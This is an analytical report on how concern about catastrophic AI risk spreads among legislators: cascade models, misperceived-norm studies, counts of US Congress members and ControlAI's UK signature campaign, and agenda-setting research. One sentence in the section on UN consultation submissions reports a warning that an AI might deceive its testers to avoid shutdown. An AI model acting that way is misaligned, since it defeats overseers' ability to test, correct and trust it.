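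Lohmann also showed that people can sensibly join a protest without overestimating anything. In one example, ten people each gain 1 if the regime falls, which happens if at least three of them protest. Each person who protests loses a random amount between 0 and 1, which only that person knows. Protesting is worthwhile if this loss is smaller than the chance that exactly two of the other nine protest, because only then does one more protester change the result. Everyone's expectations turn out to be right in three outcomes. In the first, nobody expects any protest, so nobody protests. In the second and third, each person protests with a probability of 3.6% and 28.2% respectively. The chance that the regime falls is zero in the first outcome, about 0.5% in the second and about 57% in the third.

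The same officials, with the same things to gain and lose, can end up either staying silent or speaking out. Ten committee members, any three of whom could force a hearing on AI, could stay silent for years only because each expects the others to.

### When officials copy one another

A growing number of speakers helps end the silence, but officials may also treat that number as evidence that the danger is real, which can mislead them. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) shows that sensible people who watch earlier decisions will often copy them instead of using their own information, and that the group does worse as a result. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out how this copying develops step by step.

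Suppose legislators decide one after another whether to endorse the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe. The claim is equally likely to be true or false. Each legislator has looked into it and formed an impression that has a 70% chance of being right. They can see what earlier legislators decided but not why.

The first legislator goes by their own impression. If the first endorses the claim, the second does too if their impression agrees, and tosses a coin if it doesn't, because the evidence is then evenly balanced. If both endorse it, the third should too, even if their own impression is that it is false, because the claim is still about 57% likely to be true. The third's endorsement therefore reveals nothing about their own impression, so the fourth legislator and everyone after them are in the same position as the third. This is an informational cascade, in which people's best choice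 is to follow those before them, whatever their own information suggests.

If each impression is 70% accurate, legislators who decide in turn eventually settle on the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. If 100 legislators instead compared their impressions and went with the majority, they would almost never be wrong. A cascade can just as easily lead to silence, because if the first two legislators reject the claim, the rest will follow them, including those who had found good reasons to worry.

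A long list of worried politicians is weak evidence of the risk if they all rely on the same experts. If 40 legislators repeat the 2023 statement on extinction because eminent scientists signed it, nearly all the evidence lies in what the scientists know. When three independent sources, each 70% reliable, support a claim that started with a 50% chance of being true, it becomes about 93% likely, but if two of them merely copied the third, it is only 70% likely.

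Whether the copying matters depends on what a listener wants to know. A legislator trying to decide if AI is really dangerous should ask which speakers examined the evidence themselves, and give the others little or no weight. A legislator who is already convinced, and only wonders whether enough colleagues would back a bill, can count copied statements the same as original ones, as long as the colleagues who made them intend to stick to them.

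Politicians who copy one another's views may not hold them for long. When people conform because they fear punishment, a bigger crowd usually strengthens the conformity. A cascade, in which people copy those who went before them, doesn't strengthen as it grows, because it still rests on the information of the first few people. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that a public announcement carrying slightly less information than one person's private impression can break it. They suggest hybrid corn in a New Mexico village as a possible example. The share of farmers who planted it rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later, after the villagers decided that it tasted worse. If politicians had copied their views on AI from one another, a single study could similarly undo their consensus, whether they had agreed that AI was dangerous or that there was nothing to worry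 about.

Fresh public evidence makes lasting mistakes less likely. When private impressions are 75% accurate, a queue of 1,000 people ends in the right cascade 81% of the time. With an average of ten public releases of equally accurate information along the way, that rises to 98%.

### How badly people misjudge one another

Several studies have measured the gap between what people think and what others believe they think. Only some are about politicians, and none are about AI.

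For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 American state politicians to estimate their constituents' views on nine issues. Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans did so by more. Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact politicians, which the researchers suspected was part of the reason.

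Congressional staff make similar mistakes. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2019), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, asked 101 senior staffers to estimate public opinion in their own states and districts on five policies. The estimates were systematically wrong, and they were more skewed among staffers who relied heavily on business and conservative groups for information. Staffers also tended to assume that constituents shared their views. The sample is small, and most invited staffers did not reply.

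Ordinary citizens also misjudge one another's views. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber (2022) surveyed 6,119 Americans for *Americans Experience a False Social Reality by Underestimating Popular Climate Policy Support by Nearly Half*. Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported the major climate policies in the study, but respondents guessed on average that only 37% to 43% did. This pluralistic ignorance persisted although pollsters had been publishing figures on climate opinion for years.

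These surveys show that people hold mistaken beliefs about others, but not that correcting those beliefs would change what anyone does. The best evidence on that point comes from Saudi Arabia. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) gathered 500 young married men in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30. They asked each man privately whether he agreed that women should be free to work outside the home, and then how many of the others in the room he thought would agree. About 87% agreed, and roughly three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others did.

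The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their session. All the men could then sign their wives up for a job-matching service, and about 32% of those told the figure did, compared with 23% of the rest. Three to five months later, 16% of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group. More wives in the informed group had also interviewed for such a job, but the researchers found no clear increase in the number who had one.

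Telling the men an accurate number changed their behaviour without any argument about whether women should work. This may work less well on legislators, who must usually act in public and in front of opponents. It also worked because the men had guessed too low. If officials had been guessing too high, telling them how many of their colleagues fear an AI catastrophe would have the opposite effect.

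### Fear or disbelief

People who talk to officials about AI often say that the subject sounds like science fiction, and that this puts people off raising it. In 2026, the head of CeSIA, a French think tank that works on AI safety, wrote that almost all the think tanks whose staff talked freely about extinction in private obscured it in public. CeSIA itself took the page about risks off its website to look more institutional, a decision its head later regretted.

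In another case, about ten civil society groups wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. Most had publicly called for "red lines" that AI must not cross. But their submission named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because they feared that an official who disagreed about one danger would stop reading. CeSIA spent two weeks deciding whether to sign, then declined and sent its own version, which named the risks.

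This testimony comes from one person, whose organisation would benefit if funders believed it, and it mostly concerns campaigners rather than officials. CeSIA's staff also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. Fewer than 1% described the danger in terms such as extinction, although about 7% raised loss of control in some form. The think tank's head took the low figure as a sign of self-censorship. But a group that works on schools or privacy would have little reason to mention extinction even if it felt free to.

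Campaigners disagree about how often people hold back. Some think that people who fear superintelligence often talk to politicians about bioweapons instead. They think this confuses politicians about the real worry and makes it seem shameful. Others say they hardly know anyone who does this, and think politicians have become more receptive mainly because AI has become more capable. They add that some people who sound hesitant really are uncertain and believe a badly designed attempt to stop AI development could make things worse.

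There is also a reasonable case for tact. In a first meeting, an adviser may be able to win support for a useful measure, such as incident reporting, that doesn't depend on anyone believing that AI could cause extinction. An adviser who opens with extinction may not get a second meeting. CeSIA's head accepted part of this argument, and said that organisations that look like pure advocates can lose their place in technical and diplomatic discussions. As a compromise, an adviser can bring along an outside researcher who will raise the risk of extinction. But if ten advisers are all tactful, an official may think that none of them is worried about it.

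Many officials are probably silent for simpler reasons. By the same account, most of those who organise summits or work on AI at international bodies have never had a conversation about catastrophic risk, and some who have were unconvinced. After Anthropic's Mythos model drew attention to AI and cyberattacks in 2026, officials in ministerial offices were still asking whether it was just hype. The American policy analyst Dean Ball, whom CeSIA's head cites, reported after an AI summit in Delhi that talk of very powerful AI seemed impolite in global policy circles, where people heard it as an American imperialist idea. Such officials may be keeping a worry to themselves, but they may just as easily not be worried. A sudden rise in warnings, like the one among American politicians in September 2026, doesn't show whether the speakers had been worried all along or had only just been persuaded.

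A list experiment can show whether legislators keep quiet about AI risk because they are afraid to speak or because they don't believe in it. Pollsters give half of the legislators four harmless statements, and the other half the same four plus "AI could cause human extinction". Each legislator says only how many statements they agree with, so nobody can tell what any individual thinks about AI. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.3, about 40% agree with the extra statement. If only 15% say so when a reporter asks, roughly a quarter of the legislators are hiding their view. If 40% say so openly, something other than fear is keeping the subject off the agenda. The method needs many participants, however. Even if all 535 members of Congress took part, the margin of error would probably be around 17 percentage points.

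An ordinary anonymous ballot would be more precise, as long as members trusted it. If the total were published, all of them would learn at once how many colleagues shared the worry, without anyone being exposed. CeSIA's head has suggested something similar, an anonymous joint statement for civil servants and people inside AI companies. Organising such a ballot would be risky for a campaigner, because a low published result, such as 8%, would give the worried members a stronger reason to stay silent.

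## How many officials have spoken about AI risk, and how signatures are collected

Without an anonymous ballot, the best proxy for officials' worry about AI is how many have voiced it publicly. Several counts in 2026 of US Congress members who had spoken about AI risk range from about 20 to 162 out of 535, partly because more members spoke up during the year and partly because the counters used different criteria.

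### Counting Congress

In January 2026 an online survey used Anthropic's language model Claude to search for every member's public statements on AI, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored each member on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI), how much they worried about a threat to humanity, and how far competition with China shaped their views. The author checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but warned that the scores were noisy.

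Claude found nothing substantial from 151 members. About 20 of the others seemed to take AGI seriously, and party made no clear difference. The published list has 21 names: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent.

Seven of the 21 members on that list, six of them Republicans, were mainly afraid of losing an AI race to China. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if America fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Most members who talked about AI brought up China. Being on the list therefore does not mean that a member fears a catastrophe, and a legislator who expects very powerful AI may want America to build it faster. Worry about humanity's survival was also less evenly split between the parties than belief in AGI, and most of the members who expressed it most strongly were Democrats.

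Some of the entries are debatable. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, was listed as mostly focused on the race, though he had also said that humankind might have been better off never discovering AI. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was listed with the remark that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", which is little guide to what he expects machines to do. Three of the Democrats on the list have relevant technical training or experience. Bill Foster used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies. Their warnings are better evidence of danger than those of colleagues who repeat what experts have told them.

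By July the figure in use was 40, from a tracker kept by the AI Policy Network (AIPN), an advocacy group in Washington. The head of CeSIA, the French think tank, cited it in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). The tracker counted members who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, a lower standard than "takes it seriously". When the total was 39, it included 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats.

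CeSIA's head sorts policymakers into four levels. At the first, they know that serious people see a big problem. At the second, they are convinced themselves. At the third, they push for safety, and at the fourth, they do so even when that means giving something up. In this view, the 40 members' remarks belonged to the lowest two levels, and only about three members of Congress had reached the highest. A professional policy advocate replied with eight levels, which separate people who are worried in private, whom a tracker of statements would miss, from people who have said so on the record.

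NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, published in June 2026, found a much more partisan split on the broader question of how members view AI in general. Anusha Mathur classified 256 members as generally positive about AI, critical of it, or mixed. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and fewer than 15% critical, while nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical and fewer than 15% positive. This is consistent with the tracker's even split, because "critical" included worries about privacy, jobs and state powers, and someone can be positive about AI in general while fearing that people could lose control of it.

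Mathur also emailed every member to ask if the label was right, and Democratic press officers whose bosses she had labelled critical soon sent anxious replies. A dozen members were moved to "mixed" as a result. One was Dave Min of California, who had warned at a roundtable that unaddressed harms from AI could end in "a revolution on our hands". His statement to Mathur began by mentioning exciting innovation. Only one Republican office asked for a change, and it wanted its member listed as *very* positive. Most people who compile such lists never check with the members they include, so some of those members may object to being listed.

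*Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026), published on 19 November 2026, gives the largest and most recent count. It reported that 42 senators in the incoming Congress and 120 House members had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously, meaning they earned an A or a B on Amram's grading scale. Claude did the first round of grading. Amram then checked nearly all the senators but was less thorough with the House, so the Senate count is more reliable. Chuck Schumer got a B, and Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging him to lead the Senate's Democrats, got an A for remarks such as "Frontier AI models pose risks for all of humanity today."

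Some of the increase since July must be real. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that alarm spread through Congress after insiders at Anthropic warned in September that AI could end humanity. But nobody has published counts using the same test from before and after September. Catastrophic risk also covers AI-assisted weapons, so a senator who talked only about engineered pandemics might be in Amram's count but not in AIPN's. Amram plans weekly updates, which should make changes from now on easier to interpret.

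### Does the count double every 5.5 months?

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* says the tracker's count of members of Congress rose from "a handful" in early 2023 to 40, doubling roughly every 5.5 months. That rate is too fast for the whole period. If a handful means five, the count doubled three times in the about 41 months to mid-2026, or once every 14 months or nearly so. Even if the count had started at one, it would have doubled only every 7.7 months.

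The faster rate can therefore apply only to a recent period. For example, a rise from 20 to 40 in the first half of 2026 would produce it. But with numbers this small, one event can change the rate considerably. At the House hearing on China in June 2025, three members talked about AGI or the dangers of AI.

Carried forward from July 2026, the 5.5-month rate gives

N(t) = 40 × 2^(t/5.5)

where t is in months. N reaches 535 after 20.6 months, in the spring of 2028. A month later the formula would need more members than Congress has.

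Curves like this flatten well before they hit the limit. A member can join the list only once, so each new name leaves fewer people to add. The most interested members tend to speak first, and those who remain are busier with other things or think the worry is silly. Some of those already counted retire or lose their seats. A standard model captures the first of these effects by multiplying growth by the share of possible speakers who have yet to speak:

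dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here K is the number of members who would ever speak, and r is the growth rate while N is still small. If K is all 535 members and r matches a 5.5-month doubling, the count reaches about 278, roughly half of Congress, after 20.6 months and 500 after 41 months. If 235 members would never raise the subject, K is 300 and the count after 20.6 months is about 202. The early part of the curve looks much the same in all these cases, so a few years of data are not enough to tell where it will level off.

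Adding Amram's 162 to the tracker's 40 would make the count appear to double every two months, but most of that acceleration could come from switching to a broader test.

### A dispute over 1,534 submissions

The two figures for the 1,534 submissions to the United Nations consultation, the Global Dialogue on AI governance, also differ because of definitions. CeSIA's staff searched for exact strings of letters and found "cyber" in 518 submissions (34%), "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" in 15 each, and "takeover" in one. Only 32 submissions mentioned biological risk.

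A reader objected that many submissions discussed the danger in other words, and had Claude read every submission. Claude flagged 108, or 7%, as raising loss of control, catastrophic misalignment or something similar. In one, the African Union wrote that an AI might deceive its testers to avoid being shut down. In another, a Portuguese organisation called DTx warned about AI at "a superintelligent level", a phrase that a search for "superintelligence" misses.

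CeSIA's head agreed that the search for "takeover" had been too narrow, but said that losing control of an AI is not the same as extinction. With the help of another Claude model, the think tank's head reviewed 64 submissions that CeSIA's own tool had tagged as being about AI pursuing its own goals. About nine of them, or 0.6% of all submissions, mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or an uncontrollable superintelligence.

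Both figures can be right, because they measure different things. The nine may be an undercount, since 108 submissions raised the subject in some form and CeSIA's head reread only 64. Neither figure helps much in counting officials, because many submissions came from campaign groups and research centres that had chosen to write in, though a few came from public bodies such as South Korea's AI Safety Institute.

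### How ControlAI collects signatures

Anyone counting statements has to wait for officials to speak, whereas ControlAI asks them directly. It began approaching British parliamentarians in late 2024, when it had no contacts in Parliament, and about three of its nine to fifteen staff did the work.

The fullest account is by lgonza and a co-author, from May 2026. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and was founded by some of its staff. ControlAI also provided much of the data and commented on the draft. Both authors disclose these ties, and they conclude that donors should give ControlAI more money.

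ControlAI's campaign starts with a cold approach to an MP, a peer or a member of a devolved legislature in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. If the politician agrees to meet, an adviser gives a one-to-one briefing on the risk of extinction, online or in person, and asks for a signature on a short statement. If the politician signs, ControlAI publishes their name and photograph on a web page. It then encourages supporters to speak publicly, call debates, and propose amendments or bills.

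By 5 May 2026, about 16 months after the campaign began, 125 politicians had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians it met who had not already backed the campaign went on to sign.

At that rate, if 160 different politicians had each come to a meeting without having signed, about 78 would have signed afterwards. The other 47 or so signatories must have signed by email or before their meeting. Politicians who accept a meeting about superintelligence are presumably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email, so fewer than half of Parliament would sign if ControlAI met everyone.

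A success rate near 50% is also surprising given how little most conversations change people's minds. CeSIA's head expects "almost nothing" from a single half-hour meeting with a busy official, and cites research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved attitudes by only 0.08 of a standard deviation. One explanation is that many of the politicians were already uneasy, and the briefings gave them a low-risk way to say so. If people hold back until enough others have acted, as threshold models assume, a page of familiar signatories should also make each further signature easier to get.

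Emails from the public have been less effective than meetings. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates led directly to five to ten signatures. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with about two meetings per signature.

### What the signatories put their names to

The British statement has four sentences. In the first, signatories agree that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a priority. A politician who doubts the risk can honestly agree with this sentence, because it only reports what others have said. In the second, signatories praise specialised AI in science and medicine. In the third, they give their own view, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". In the last, they say Britain can secure AI's benefits and limit its risks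 by "delivering on its promise" to regulate the most powerful systems.

This wording lets a Labour MP sign without attacking the government, because signatories ask ministers only to do what they have promised. Signing the British statement does not mean endorsing ControlAI's broader goal, which is to prohibit the development of superintelligence everywhere.

The ControlAI list covers a wide political range, including John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party; Desmond Swayne, from the right of the Conservatives; Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI; and two bishops. This range helps ControlAI more than another name from an already well-represented party would, because an undecided Conservative can see that signing would not look like joining a left-wing cause.

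The total can fall when signatories leave office. Scotland and Wales elected new parliaments on 7 May 2026, two days after the count of 125, so some of the 32 devolved signatories may have left soon afterwards.

### Eight other campaigns

To judge whether 125 was a lot, lgonza and the co-author picked eight other British campaigns.

| Campaign | Names collected | Length of campaign | What people agreed to |
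|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | A statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI |
| Zero Hour | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | Support for a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | A referendum on EU membership |
| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | Broad environmental principles |
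| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 politicians | 3 years | Open letters against net zero policies |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | A pledge made through an online form |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 12 months | A pledge about how to vote |
| Results UK | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | Membership of informal all-party groups |
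| The Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | A motion calling for a climate law |

The paper places ControlAI at or near the top for how quickly it gathered signatures. On these figures, it gained about eight a month, slightly more than the People's Pledge and twice as many as Zero Hour. Its issue was also less familiar when it began. Britain already had a climate law when Zero Hour began, and 61% of the public wanted a referendum before the People's Pledge launched. According to the paper, Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI before ControlAI started.

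Several of the comparisons are loose. Voters, councillors and peers take different risks when they sign something, and the authors chose which campaigns to include. They rate the difficulty of ControlAI's request as "high", the same as Zero Hour's, though Zero Hour asks politicians to back a particular bill. They also say ControlAI reached 8.9% of all parliamentarians, but that figure seems to include signatories from the devolved legislatures without including those legislatures' other members in the total. With about 1,700 members across all the chambers, the share is nearer 7%.

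The Conservative Environment Network, which depends on one party, fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the Conservatives lost the 2024 election. ControlAI's list is less vulnerable to one party's defeat because it includes members of every large party.

### The Big Ask

ControlAI's supporters would most like to match the Big Ask, a campaign that the environmental group Friends of the Earth launched in May 2005 with Thom Yorke, the singer of Radiohead. The campaign called for a law, the first of its kind in any country, that would require the government to cut Britain's carbon emissions every year.

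Friends of the Earth had 120 to 150 staff, of whom perhaps 10 to 20 worked on Parliament. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations joined a coalition called Stop Climate Chaos. The campaign asked MPs to sign an early day motion, a formal text that any MP can add their name to but that the Commons rarely debates. Signing one is easy, but this motion was unusually specific. It referred to a bill that a cross-party group of MPs had already presented and called for carbon dioxide emissions to fall by 3% a year.

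In all, 412 MPs signed, or 64% of the House of Commons. Eighteen months after the launch, the government included a Climate Change Bill in the Queen's Speech, which sets out its plans for the coming session. The bill became the Climate Change Act in November 2008, which set a legally binding target of an 80% cut in greenhouse gases by 2050, measured against 1990, and created an independent committee to monitor progress. The Act used five-year budgets instead of the annual cuts that campaigners had asked for.

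The signatures came before the law, but so did other developments. Most British politicians already accepted in 2005 that climate change was real and serious. David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, wanted to make his party look greener and called for a climate bill in the autumn of 2006. That October, the government published the economist Nicholas Stern's review of the costs of climate change. Ministers who might otherwise have ignored a motion were now competing with the opposition to look greener.

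Even so, the motion probably helped. Once more than half of the Commons had publicly asked for the same kind of bill, ministers could expect it to pass, and every MP who signed could see that they were in the majority. ControlAI's 46 or so MPs are about 7% of the Commons, which is enough to call debates and propose amendments but not to show ministers that a bill would pass.

The Big Ask was also faster than the table suggests. Early day motions lapse when a parliamentary session ends, so the 412 MPs must have signed within about 18 months, a rate of about 23 a month. But the Big Ask also had far more staff. ControlAI gained 2.6 signatories a month for each adviser, compared with between 1.1 and 2.3 for the Big Ask. If only MPs are counted, ControlAI's figure falls to about one. These figures don't account for the 200,000 people who wrote letters, which made the work of Friends of the Earth's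 staff easier.

### Who meets the ministers

While ControlAI was briefing backbenchers, AI companies and their allies were talking to the government. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings with industry in official records of ministers' meetings between October 2024 and December 2025. Of these, 314 were at the technology department, about five a week. Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry groups together had 28. ControlAI had about one ministerial-level meeting across all departments.

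The imbalance also exists in Brussels. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, cited in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*.

Many of the 530 meetings may not have covered safety rules, since ministers have ordinary reasons to meet technology firms, such as data centres, jobs and government contracts. British records also omit companies' contacts with MPs and with ministers' political advisers. ControlAI chose to focus on backbenchers, so comparing its ministerial meetings with the industry's makes it look weaker than it is.

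Still, ministers control most of what Parliament passes, so a campaign that persuades 50 backbenchers and no ministers can mostly just embarrass the government. Embarrassment sometimes works, as it did with the upskirting bill, but that bill was cheap and no industry opposed it.

### From signatures to clauses

Signatories have begun to act in Parliament. By May 2026 the House of Lords had held two debates on superintelligence and extinction, and a committee of backbenchers had approved a further debate on advanced AI in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber.

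The most concrete step so far is NC12 ("new clause 12"), an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed it on 18 March 2026, and ControlAI helped to draft it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, defined as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security, or severe and widespread harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on what could cause such an emergency, including the development of superintelligent AI.

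Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru cosponsored the amendment. Even if all eleven had signed ControlAI's statement, they would be only about a quarter of the MPs who signed it. Sponsors of an amendment don't need a long list of names and may not have asked everyone. But signatories can also disagree about details of NC12, such as who decides that an emergency has begun and whether shutting down a data centre would cut off hospitals that rely on it.

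Amendment NC12 has one practical advantage over a new bill: it is attached to a bill the government wants. As of May 2026, the Commons had not yet considered the amendment. Ministers could use their majority to vote it down, but they would first have to explain in public why they don't want the power.

Sobel followed it in September 2026 with a bill on superintelligence. Sobel is a backbencher, so it is a private member's bill, and few of those become law.

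### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has tried the same method in Canada with a more demanding text, which commits signatories to supporting a ban and not just regulation. The statement calls superintelligence a threat to national security and says that Canada should negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit its development.

One ControlAI employee met about 100 Canadian lawmakers in roughly nine months. By June 2026 the ControlAI page listed 13 entries, from three Liberal MPs, four Conservative MPs, four senators, an independent MP and Martin Champoux, who signed "on behalf of the MPs of Bloc Québécois". The total changes a good deal depending on whether Champoux's entry counts as one signature or as a whole party's. On the British list, each politician signs individually.

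The Canadian campaign has collected fewer signatures, but Canadian parliamentarians held several hearings on the risks of superintelligence after the briefings, according to lgonza. For such a short campaign, that compares well with Britain's debates.

In the United States, ControlAI reports briefing more than 100 "members of Congress and staff" since mid-2025. Most were staff. By May 2026 its advisers had met 18 members in person, along with staff from more than 90 offices. The group has also helped people send over 195,000 messages asking their representatives to support a ban on superintelligence. It refuses to back a moratorium on building data centres, despite plenty of public support for one, because it thinks this would do nothing about the risk of extinction.

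## How news coverage and party leaders shape public concern

Few voters will read ControlAI's list of signatories or the transcript of a congressional hearing. Most people who learn that officials worry about AI learn it from the news, which carries only a small part of what officials say. So a warning's effect on the public depends on which statements reporters cover and whom their readers trust.

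### What people think about

In 1963 the political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think, but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Researchers call this second effect agenda-setting. If a newspaper puts AI on its front page every day for a month, its readers may disagree about AI as much as before, but more of them will mention it when asked what the government should work on.

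The classic test, McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), compared voters' priorities with news coverage during the 1968 US presidential campaign. Interviewers asked 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly chosen a candidate, to name the two or three main things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. The researchers also sorted by issue the political coverage in the five newspapers, two magazines and two television networks that supplied almost all of the town's political news. The correlation between the voters' priorities and the amount of coverage was 0.967 for major stories and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

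Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are based on only five issues. Foreign policy made up 10% of the major items, law and order 6%, and fiscal policy, welfare and civil rights 2% each. The correlation could be very high even if voters and editors agreed on little more than the top two.

McCombs and Shaw also accepted that a correlation couldn't prove that the news influenced voters' concerns. Editors and voters might have been reacting to the same events, or editors might have been printing what readers already cared about. The researchers thought the first explanation implausible because voters had almost no other way to follow national politics. But American soldiers were dying in Vietnam, and families with sons of draft age had reason to care about the war regardless of how newspapers covered it.

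Among the 45 voters who leaned towards a candidate, priorities matched the news as a whole better than news about their own side in 18 of 24 comparisons. This suggests that voters also noticed news about the other side. A Democrat's speech about AI may therefore make Republican voters think about the subject, even if they disagree with the speech.

Many later studies repeated the comparison, and McCombs reports that most found correlations of at least 0.5. Reviewing this research, Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) called the evidence mixed but mostly supportive, and strongest for issues that most people don't experience directly, such as foreign policy. Catastrophic AI risk is an extreme case. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so people have to rely on what others tell them about risks such as loss of control.

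### An experiment in real newsrooms

The best evidence on causation comes from *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017), which randomized when news outlets published certain stories. The researchers spent nearly five years persuading outlets to take part. In each of 35 experiments between October 2014 and March 2016, two to five outlets, mostly small, agreed to write about the same subject within a broad policy area such as immigration, climate or jobs. The researchers chose the publication week at random from two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar, then compared the number of Twitter posts about the policy area in the two weeks.

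On average, about three extra articles led to 13,166 extra posts over the week, an increase of about 10%. The researchers report an increase of 62.7% because they compare the week's extra posts with one normal day's total. Posts rose by 19.4% on the first day, and the effect was gone by the sixth. It was about the same for Democrats and Republicans, and it came partly from new people joining in, nearly 3,300 of them on the first day.

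The articles also moved the balance of opinion in the posts by 2.3 percentage points towards the view in the articles. This fits Cohen's remark fairly well, since the articles had a clear effect on how much people talked about a subject but a small effect on what they said about it.

Posting about an issue on Twitter is very different from voting on it, and the researchers mostly chose quiet weeks, when a story has less competition. Larger outlets may have much larger effects. When the New York Times ran a story about fracking and drinking water, posts about water quality rose by more than 300% in a day, though this was a single case with no comparison week.

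If stories about AI risk work the same way, people discuss each one for a few days and then lose interest. An issue needs steady news coverage to stay in people's minds. Officials are well placed to generate it, because every hearing, letter and vote gives reporters a new reason to write.

### Why reporters listen to officials

Officials also affect which opinions reporters quote. In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), Bennett proposed that journalists "index" the range of views in their coverage to the range of views among powerful officials. The news carries both sides of an issue while Congress is arguing about it, but once Congress stops, critics outside government drop out of the coverage too, even if there are as many of them as before.

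Journalists can defend this habit as democratic, since voters elected the officials but not the critics. It also saves them from deciding for themselves whose views deserve space. When Bennett complained to NBC's evening news anchor, Tom Brokaw, that coverage of El Salvador had mostly ended, Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do once Congress stopped talking about it.

Bennett tested the idea on the New York Times's coverage of Nicaragua from January 1983 to October 1986. President Reagan wanted Congress to pay for the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Of the 889 opinions in the paper's news stories, 604 came from US government sources and only 139 from other American sources, including interest groups and opinion polls. Polls showed that an average of almost 60% of the public opposed Reagan's policy, but the news stories referred to polls just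 30 times.

In the spring of 1986 the White House and its allies accused vulnerable House members of being soft on communism, and opposition in the House collapsed. Congressional critics' share of the opinions in the news fell from 19% to 5%. Criticism on the paper's opinion pages also fell to its earlier low as Congress voted on $100 million in military aid. Over the 17 periods Bennett compared, congressional and editorial opposition rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.63 or 0.76 depending on the measure.

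The study's main claim depends on a weak measure of opposition in Congress. Bennett counted how often that opposition appeared in the Times, so the figures can't show how far critics had gone quiet and how far the paper had stopped quoting them. Reporters also follow officials less closely on some subjects than on others. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, people outside the US government supplied far more of the criticism on American evening news than officials did.

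The theory only partly fits AI. The 2023 statement on extinction made headlines although few officials had signed it, and the alarm in Congress in September 2026 followed warnings from insiders at Anthropic. Scientists and company staff can evidently get into the news without help from officials. But officials can turn a warning into a dispute over a bill or a hearing, which gives reporters a date and an outcome to cover. If Bennett is right, coverage of AI risk will shrink when officials stop arguing about it, even if scientists remain just as worried.

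### Taking sides

Few people have time to work out for themselves whether AI could cause a catastrophe. It is easier to see what trusted politicians say. A signal like this from a politician or other prominent person is called an elite cue, and it can change minds without conveying any information about AI. For example, a Republican voter who hears that Senator Hawley is worried about AI learns that a Republican can worry about it, but learns nothing about how AI works.

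In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller gave the standard account of how cues work. He argued that people rarely have fixed opinions on particular issues and instead put together an answer when asked. The process has three steps, according to MIT OpenCourseWare slides for a politics course. People first receive some of the messages in circulation. They then accept those that fit their existing loyalties, along with some they would have rejected if they had known the source. When a pollster calls, they average whatever comes to mind.

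Suppose a woman has heard ten things about AI, four of them alarming and six reassuring. A pollster asks if AI is dangerous, three of the ten come to mind at random, and she goes with the majority. She will say yes a third of the time. If she then hears two more alarming things on the news, she will say yes half the time, even though she has not changed her mind about any of the original ten. The real effect should be larger, because recent ideas come to mind more easily.

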